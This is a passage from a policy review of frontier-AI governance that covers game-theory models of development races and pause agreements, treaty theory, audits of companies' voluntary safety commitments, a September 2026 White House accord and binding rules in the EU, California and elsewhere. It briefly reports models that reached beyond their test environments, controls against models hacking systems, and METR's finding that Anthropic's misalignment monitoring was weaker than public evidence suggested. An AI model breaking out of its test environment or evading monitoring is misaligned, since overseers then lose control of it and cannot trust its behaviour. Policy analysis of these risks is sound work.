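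Han and colleagues propose letting developers first decide whether to pledge to work safely. If both pledge and one then works unsafely, its rival or an institution penalizes it. If either declines, there is no agreement and no penalty. The most successful pledging strategy works safely if the other developer has also pledged and unsafely otherwise, so refusing to pledge brings no head start. At low risk, developers who refused the pledge and took risks prevailed. In the lower part of the middle zone, developers who pledged and punished those who broke the pledge prevailed, and at higher risk developers worked safely without pledging. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares this approach with penalizing all unsafe work. Both reduce unsafe work in the middle zone, but only penalties limited to broken pledges leave behaviour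 in the low-risk zone unchanged.

Developers in the model choose whether to make these pledges, but they are penalized for breaking them. Most diplomatic pledges, including the Seoul commitments of 2024, carry no such penalty. Without it, a developer in the model can pledge, cheat and keep the gains, and cheats did appear in the simulations when punishing them was inefficient. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing pledges through legal contracts. California's SB 53 similarly enforces frameworks that developers write themselves, although large developers cannot opt out. The model therefore supports letting developers choose whether to pledge only if breaking a pledge has consequences. Audits would be needed to find out whether companies keep pledges without them.

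The payoffs also leave out harm to third parties, since a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's own gains. This omission matters a great deal in the low-risk zone. At a disaster probability of 0.15, two unsafe developers together earn about 29 more per round than two safe ones. That advantage would disappear if a disaster also did outsiders more than about 193 worth of harm on the same scale. This is only a quarter more than the unsafe pair would earn if nothing went wrong, and the harm from the catastrophes that governments discussed in 2026 would far exceed anything two companies could ever earn. The payoffs also omit what users gain from faster progress, which would add to the case for the unsafe pair.

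Other models fill some of these gaps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed continuously, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both, so each has a stake in the other's caution. *Trust or Check?* (2026) adds users who decide how closely to monitor an AI company. In its model, companies can shift growing risks onto users unless monitoring is easy enough. In the work behind *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), regulation and safe development succeeded only when users based their trust in developers on how well the regulators performed.

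Applying an imitation model to catastrophe has a deeper problem, because developers in the model learn which strategy works best by watching many others succeed and fail. This describes learning from product recalls or data breaches fairly well, but nobody could learn this way about a disaster that happens once and cannot be undone.

Han and colleagues note that a vaccine developer collects its prize only after satisfying an authority that the vaccine is safe, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy its product and take the profit. A pre-deployment licence would likewise withhold the prize until the AI developer had met the safety conditions. This would remove much of the reward for careless speed without any need to catch and fine offenders afterwards. Han and colleagues left this case for future work.

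### Treaties without an enforcer

No authority stands above states to impose penalties, so Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties states would keep purely out of self-interest. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains that economists usually model this in two stages. Some states first form a coalition, which then acts as one player while every outsider acts for itself. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* defines a coalition as stable if no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, and the members are better off than they would be without cooperation.

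In a simple model, ten states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state will act alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten act, each gets a net benefit of 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

Full cooperation is unstable because a state that leaves the group of ten no longer has to restrain itself but still benefits from the restraint of the other nine, so it gets 9 instead of 6.5. Members have the same incentive to leave until only four remain. Each of the four gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would each get −0.5 and would give up, and the leaver would get nothing, so all four stay. Outsiders have no reason to join, since each gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. The stable coalition therefore has four members, and the ten states together gain 26,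 compared with 65 under full cooperation. To keep all ten in, the treaty needs a penalty for leaving that exceeds 2.5, the difference between 9 and 6.5.

The number of states that will cooperate depends heavily on the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) found that three countries can be too many for full cooperation in some cases, while in others 200 are few enough. Cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most. If the benefit in the ten-state case rises from 1 to 1.5, the stable coalition shrinks from four members to three, because three states now gain enough to carry on by themselves and a fourth, knowing this, stays out.

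Barrett argued from this theory, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, that negotiators should worry more about withdrawal than cheating, since a state that may lawfully withdraw has no need to cheat. Deterring withdrawal takes the largest penalty, and parties that can credibly threaten that penalty can also deter smaller breaches. He criticised the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for bargaining over targets before asking what they could enforce. AI negotiators could easily make the same mistake, because thresholds and tests are more interesting to discuss than the consequences for a country that leaves.

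Threats of large penalties are often not credible, because the penalties also hurt those who impose them. Barrett thought the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals were an exception. The parties feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty, so they had their own reasons to restrict trade with those countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a coalition of democracies would open its markets only to AI services with verified safety. A government that had imposed costs on its own developers would have some interest in keeping out untested competitors, which makes the threat more credible. The threat would have less effect on China, whose developers have a large home market. The restrictions would also be hard to extend beyond AI services, since customs officers cannot tell whether a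 foreign company used an untested model to design the goods it exports.

Cooperation looks easier for frontier AI than for climate change in one respect, the number of states involved. Barrett stressed that cooperation between two states differs sharply from cooperation among three or more. Two states that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain full cooperation, while a larger group may be unable to do so once its members are free to renegotiate. The United States and China come close to being such a pair because of their share of the world's AI computing power. But according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, more efficient algorithms will keep lowering the computing power that dangerous capabilities require. Each new country that can reach those capabilities brings the problem closer to the ten-state case.

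The pessimism about coalition size is open to question, though a larger coalition helps only if it does more. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, observed that economists' consensus on small coalitions came from examples with particular mathematical forms. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* reports that the basic model allows at most three signatories, but that the coalition can be much larger once countries trade.

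### Depth against participation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, a treaty that obliges the United States to keep voluntary testing would have almost no depth, while one that requires a licence for every frontier model would be very deep.

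In an invented example, two countries each charge 100% tariffs and could agree to lower them. A country that breaks the agreement gains until the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs. To sustain a 5% cut, the countries must threaten to retaliate for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even a threat to retaliate forever sustains a cut of only 37.19%. The exact figures are specific to this example, but more generally, the more a treaty requires of its parties, the more they gain by breaking it and the more punishment is needed to deter them.

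Legal scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, by contrast, attributed most treaty breaches to vague texts, weak administrations and unexpected events, and recommended assistance and openness over punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that states comply without punishment mainly because they sign undemanding treaties, just as an orchestra that rehearses little can avoid mistakes by playing easy pieces.

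A deep treaty with strong penalties will probably attract fewer members, and the free-riding Barrett describes can occur even within a treaty that everyone has joined. If the parties negotiate by consensus, they may all sign but do too little. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, likewise found that a coalition can be large if its members cooperate only partially. Barrett preferred "broad but shallow" treaties for problems like climate change, where the total cost falls as more countries take part. Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a large community.

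For frontier AI, the answer depends on how harm arises. If one careless release anywhere could cause a global disaster, a strict treaty that leaves out one frontier state achieves little, and a lighter duty that covers all of them may be better. If harm grows with the number of poorly tested releases, a strict treaty among most frontier states would remove much of it. In either case, the few governments with frontier developers matter most, though the others could give a treaty legitimacy and markets.

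Downs and colleagues give another reason to expect weak penalties, even among willing governments. Political leaders know that a domestic industry may one day press them to break the rules, but they can't predict when. They therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough that they can still break the rules when that pressure comes. A government that hosts a leading AI company would have the same incentive.

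### Soft law and two kinds of uncertainty

International agreements can be hard or soft in three ways: how firmly they bind, how precise they are, and how much power they give a third party to interpret and apply them. Guzman (2003) pointed out that formal treaties, mandatory dispute resolution and monitoring all increase what a party loses by violating an agreement. This makes promises more believable, but it also makes badly drafted ones more damaging.

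Soft law has advantages when states do not know what they are agreeing to. It is quicker to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and lets governments with different aims reach agreement. A state that cannot foresee the effects of a rule may accept precise terms if they are not binding, or binding terms if they are vague. The Seoul commitments on AI are fairly specific but not binding, while the Council of Europe's AI convention is binding but vague about private companies. States can also write precise, binding rules with a fixed date for renegotiation, which partly answers the objection that law locks in today's guesses.

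The strength of the case for soft law depends on what the parties are unsure about. A soft agreement lets parties who do not know which tests reveal dangerous capabilities experiment and compare results, but it does not reassure those who doubt that a rival will keep its word. Governments negotiating over frontier AI have both doubts, so they could reasonably use soft law for the content of tests and hard law for the duty to carry them out and let others check.

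*Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes binding and voluntary rules as alternatives, complements and antagonists. Negotiators might later use a voluntary testing standard as the text of a treaty, but a government reluctant to negotiate one might also cite the standard as its best argument for not doing so.

### Formal work on AI agreements

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which harms both states. The most important quantity is how bad losing control would be compared with the value of winning safely.

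If the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and the capability needed for superintelligence is fairly certain, the formulas give two thresholds. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if that ratio is at least about 8.9. Both states therefore race when the ratio is below 1.6, and both pause without a treaty when it is above 8.9. In the wide range between, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and an agreement could change the outcome because each state would rather pause if it could trust the other to do so. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it.

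*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats the race as a problem of trust, and infers that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. In a trust problem, a state will keep the agreement if it is confident enough that the other side is complying, whereas in a prisoners' dilemma it breaks the agreement whenever it can.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Two members of the group are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. Their evidence reflects the views of researchers and the public more than those of the governments that would have to sign. Finke assumes that the signatories of a treaty would regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. Kratsios's speech to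 the Security Council suggests that the US government did not share that view in 2025.

The most detailed model is in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). A leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause capability research and pay for monitoring, but either may secretly break the pause. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other advances 0.6. A country that catches the other cheating will resume racing, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, so the threat is credible. A 32% chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating, because cheating would yield an expected 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no more than complying yields. This requirement is surprisingly low, but the safety it provides is limited, because a country that cheated anyway would go undetected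 about two times in three.

In Gan's model, a pause gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up with the leader faster. It needs 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring must become more intensive to detect cheating within the shorter period, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

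A pause on research is much harder to verify than a rule about release. Other governments can see that a company has released a model, so they only need to check whether it met the conditions first. However, a release rule does not cover a company's internal use of its models.

Fast detection helps any agreement because it shrinks the lead that tempts a state to break it first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that with almost real-time verification, a violator might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that having few developers makes violations easier to see but does not remove the cost of negotiating and verifying each deal.

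That model also assumes that safety research before deployment has diminishing returns. If three months of research revealed half of what can be learned about an AI system's safety, six months would reveal three quarters. A short compulsory wait would then provide much of the benefit of a long one.

### Inputs nobody has measured

These models can reveal flaws in arguments, such as the argument that competition alone will make every safety rule fail, or that a shared interest in survival will make states cooperate. They can also show which facts matter most. None of them can establish how likely an AI agreement is to succeed, because the answer depends on inputs that the modellers had to choose.

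| Input | Value chosen | Effect of another value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gained by unsafe work (Han and colleagues) | 1.5 times | At 1.1 times, the low-risk zone ends at a disaster probability of 0.09, not 0.33 |
| Chance that a racing winner loses control (Roussel and colleagues) | 15% | At 5%, a state level with its rival joins a pause only if losing control is 2.9 times as bad as winning is good, not 1.6 |
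| Growth of computing power (Gan) | Doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 3 months, the agreement lasts 10.9 months, not 18.9 |
| Cost of monitoring (Gan) | 27 per unit | At 54, no agreement is possible |

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and strategic control. His results are also sensitive to how dangerous the race is. His main example uses milder risks than the scenario behind the rest of his model, which gives a full-speed race an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With that figure, the leader would at first rather let a cheat win than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible and an agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much safer race, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

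The 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as permanent loss of control. These are opinions about an event that none of the respondents had observed. In Han and colleagues' race model, a 15% risk would put developers in the zone where safety rules reduce welfare if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and in the zone that needs intervention if it is only 1.1 times as fast.

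Some of this ignorance is avoidable. Developers know how many weeks their safety tests add to a release and could publish the figure. Governments could run trial inspections of data centres to find out what monitoring costs. The probability of a catastrophe can't be measured in these ways because there is no series of past cases to count.

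## Audits of voluntary commitments by AI companies

In the formal models, a pledge restrained developers only if breaking it left them worse off. Since 2023, AI companies have been making promises to governments with no penalty for breaking them, and several groups have checked whether the companies followed through. These audits are the most direct evidence on whether voluntary commitments work.

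### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The three-page text contains eight commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to bring in outside experts for major releases. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. In the other commitments, they promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, and do research on social problems.

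A promise such as "protecting children" cannot be scored directly as kept or broken, so Wang and colleagues divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores, and gave a source and a quotation for each. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. The two researchers agreed on 363 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and much of it came from vague wording in the commitments.

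The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Early signatories also did better. The July 2023 group averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. This is nearly the same finding as the one about the Forum, because the first seven signatories were the six companies that belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024 plus Inflection, which scored 37%. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or large frontier developers may be more likely both to join such a body and to publish a lot about safety.

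The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only five published safety evaluations of their main model. Seven documented internal red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming that covered every risk area in the commitment. Companies scored an average of 35% on red-teaming, the commitment closest to a pre-deployment rule. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

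### What a zero means

A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore keep the other seven in full and still score badly.

Security of model weights had the lowest average, 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The paper gives 22.9% elsewhere, entirely because Palantir is scored zero in one place and 100% in the other.) Many of these zeros probably reflect secrecy rather than negligence, since developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights and some good reasons not to describe how they do so. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company gave evidence on each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

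The 34% average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse. Such a reward works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that offers one has strong reason to publicize it. Eight companies scored zero, and on this commitment a zero is much more likely to mean that the company did not do what it promised.

Scores could also be too high. The commitment on labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do make them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

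The July 2023 commitments were also weak in scope, because they applied only to models more powerful than any then released. A company that stayed behind the leaders could have complied without doing anything. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one.

Companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence of sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a bug bounty program without specifying that it covered AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each commitment. Such a report would take little work, and it is hard to see a good argument against it. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments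 beside its actions.

### Seoul, Hiroshima and the company indices

The Seoul commitments of 2024 gave auditors more to assess, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52%.

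Two of the gaps found in nearly every framework affect the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stayed too high. Companies generally gave no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate and did not specify a capability level at which they would pause development. Without a limit set in advance, an outsider can't establish that a company should have stopped, which makes the promise almost impossible to break and therefore almost impossible to audit.

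The criteria are demanding, and some of the low marks reflect the state of the science. Industries with long accident records can estimate how often a component fails, but AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophes. This is a better excuse for not estimating the probability of a catastrophe than for not setting a stopping point, since a company can decide which test result would make it stop without knowing the exact odds.

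The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process has 11 commitments, on subjects that include risk management, data protection and transparency. Companies did not sign it the way they signed the White House text. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, began publishing companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Common questions make companies easier to compare, and this is close to the standard report that Wang and colleagues wanted. But companies describe their own practices and the OECD does not grade the answers, so readers learn only what each company is willing to say publicly.

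In the December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, an independent assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts graded eight companies. The highest overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The panel graded companies partly on what it thinks they should do, which may be more than they promised. A poor grade is therefore evidence that a company falls short of the experts' standards, but not necessarily that it broke a commitment.

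### Late reports and revised frameworks

Dated cases are less open to interpretation than scores. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card, a short document on a model's performance and safety, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told TechCrunch it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft safety framework in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish a revised version by May, but did not finish it until August. It released Grok 4 in July and published the model card in August.

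Google and OpenAI each relied on a definition that they applied to their own models, Google on that of an experimental release and OpenAI on that of a frontier model. Companies can still dispute definitions under a law, but someone else makes the final decision. Under California's SB 53, the computing power used in training determines which models count as frontier, and a large developer could face a penalty for a report that is three weeks late.

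Changes to the frameworks matter more in the long run than late paperwork. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

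In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and was removed in the third version. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors racing ahead. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

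This is about the most direct test available of the claim that competition weakens voluntary restraint. Two leading developers made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do, and one of them had built much of its reputation on caution. A defender of voluntary commitments could fairly answer that both companies changed their policies publicly and gave reasons, which is better than quietly ignoring them. Some of what they removed may also have been unworkable. However, a commitment that lasts only until a rival gets ahead offers little protection when people would most want it.

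A law like California's would not have prevented either change, since it lets developers rewrite their frameworks if they publish their reasons. To preserve the frameworks' content, a law would have to set minimum requirements itself.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. One of its two pages is for signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has four layers of controls and audits, which overlap with the 2023 commitments less than one might expect.

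| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Red-teaming of models, with a detailed regime for major public releases | Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checks | A general promise to empower trust and safety teams | An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
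| Outsiders | Independent experts take part in red-teaming; rewards for people who report flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work |
| Board of directors | No commitment | An independent committee receives reports from the control teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes problems |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations, uses and safety evaluations | Not among the four layers |
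| Weight security and content labels | A commitment on each | Not among the four layers |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |
| Later law | Companies intend to keep the commitments until rules on the same issues take effect | Companies accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law |

The accord is stronger than the 2023 text in two respects. It covers training, including that of models a company has not released but may be using internally, whereas the 2023 red-teaming regime centred on public releases. This change follows a series of incidents, recounted by Mascellino, in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. The accord also addresses whether safeguards work, while an auditor of the 2023 text could often establish only that a company had published something about them.

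The main weakness of the four layers is secrecy. The companies that made commitments in 2023 promised to report publicly, and that commitment produced much of the evidence used in the later audit. Under the four layers, findings go to a committee of the company's own board. If the companies publish nothing more, a future version of the Wang study could confirm that an auditor had visited but show almost nothing about what the auditor found.

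Wang and colleagues had asked for commitments that are precise, aimed at the right companies, and open to public verification. The accord targets companies reasonably well. It applies to those that train and deploy frontier models, and the list of signatories is short, though it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which signed commitments in 2023. It does badly on precision because nothing in its four layers defines a working control or the independence of an auditor. The deadlines that the companies added in December settle when they must hire auditors but not how strict those auditors should be, which is harder to agree on.

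The people involved disagreed about how much they had achieved with the accord. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start, but Trump continued to oppose federal legislation that might follow.

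That legislation stalled the same day. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would have made review of AI models mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to a report from Warner's office, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The episode is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported the bill in a vote. Separate talks between the parties had also stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

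### What evaluators learn from inside

Outside evaluators with access to a company can see information that auditors of public documents miss. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of one part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions.

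METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, but it credited this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

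A scorer using public documents would have given Anthropic full marks for publishing a risk report, but could not have discovered the problem with monitoring. The review therefore casts some doubt on high scores in the other audits as well as low ones. If the models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to do great harm, that conclusion has to be checked again for each more capable model, and a promise to publish one report doesn't guarantee further checks.

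Anthropic and OpenAI have since widened this kind of access. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

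Comparing METR's voluntary reviews to bank examinations makes them look stronger than they are. A bank cannot choose its examiner or limit what the examiner looks at, and the examiner's agency can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish an unfavourable review, as it did, and hope that somebody acts on it. Still, a review this critical, produced with the company's help, is evidence that voluntary access can reveal information companies would not have disclosed themselves. But it covers only one company, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to grant access.

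### From pledge to law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reasonably reply that if pledges are trials for later laws, low scores in the first two years are not a strong objection. Safety frameworks are the best example of a pledge that led to a law. Companies promised at Seoul to publish them, and SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models relies on similar documents.

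The 2023 commitments were meant to last only until regulation arrived, and companies still describe pledges this way. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the "building blocks" of a safety framework that already exist in the United States. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the June 2026 proposal would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation and then lists what Anthropic has already done voluntarily towards them. In Britain, the AI Security Institute offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not seek to impose requirements.

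Microsoft, which signed in 2023, has moved furthest towards supporting binding rules. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and recommends that governments build on standards and practices already emerging in the industry. These proposals support the defenders' account of how pledges turn into rules, but they also show that Microsoft, after three years of making voluntary commitments, no longer considers them enough at the frontier.

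California and Europe have turned some voluntary practices into law, but after three years of commitments Congress has not passed a federal statute on frontier models. Pledges may also delay legislation by giving politicians who oppose it something to cite instead. Duball described the September accord as a stopgap for legislation that the president did not want. When a practice does become law, much of its value depends on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

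### What companies would have done anyway

None of these audits measures the effect of a pledge. That would require knowing what the same companies would have done without one, and the White House study has only one set of scores, from the end of 2024, with no baseline from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem and wanted companies to report on their actions partly to find out whether signing had changed anything.

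Some promises were probably easy to keep because companies already wanted to do what they promised. Every company described its models' capabilities, as any seller would. Six of the eight companies with audio or image models sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition for content labels, so they had their own reasons to adopt such labels. This fits what Downs and colleagues suspect, that compliance is often high because agreements demand little. A low score does not prove that a pledge failed, either, because a company that scored 37% might have scored 20% if it had never signed.

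There are too few non-signatories to make a useful comparison with signatories. Researchers studying self-regulation in the chemical industry could compare member firms with many non-members, but nearly every leading Western AI developer has signed something, most within a few months of one another. Apple joined a year late and scored far below the others, but it had only five months before the evidence cutoff, and one unusual company can't serve as a control group.

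The companies that signed the White House accord could, with little effort, make the next audit more useful by publishing a description of their existing controls before their January deadline for minimum internal standards. An auditor could later see which controls had changed.

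## Binding rules now in force and what they require before release

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but California, the European Union, China and South Korea have binding rules for AI developers. New York's rules take effect in January 2027. Most of these rules let a company release a model without permission. China's come closest to requiring permission, and they mainly concern the content of a chatbot's answers.

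The table places each regime on the ladder of duties: publishing and notifying at the bottom, then giving access for testing and waiting before release, and getting permission at the top.

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties before release | Highest rung | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 10^25 operations in training, or designation by the Commission | Notify; assess and reduce risks; report by release | Access for testing, if the Commission demands it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
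| China's generative AI measures | A public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Permission, in practice | Suspension of the service |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report on the model and, for large developers, a safety framework | Publish | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | Publish | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
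| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations | Assess and reduce risks; send results to the ministry | Notify | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Council of Europe convention (not yet in force) | None specific to frontier models | None specific to release | None | None |

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU's rules also cover models some way behind the frontier.

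Companies plan their computing power in advance, so they know early that a model will cross the threshold, and the two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission may pass before training has finished. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, which matters if developers learn to build dangerous capabilities with less computing power.

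The main duties are short. Under the European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to expose weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, turned these duties into a procedure. A company that signs the code agrees to do the following before it releases a model:

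1. Confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. Identify and analyse the model's systemic risks. The company brings in independent evaluators or explains why an exception applies.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead.
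4. Give the AI Office a model report by the day of release, with a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable.

The third step resembles the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay too high, but it is easier to audit. For the main categories of risk, companies must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. However, each company chooses its own levels and decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it may express its estimate of the risk as a word such as "moderate".

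The fourth step gives the AI Office no time to examine the report before release. A company acting in good faith may even deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if it promptly sends an interim version containing its justification. A three-week delay is about as long as Google took to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but here the regulator would already have the company's reasons for going ahead.

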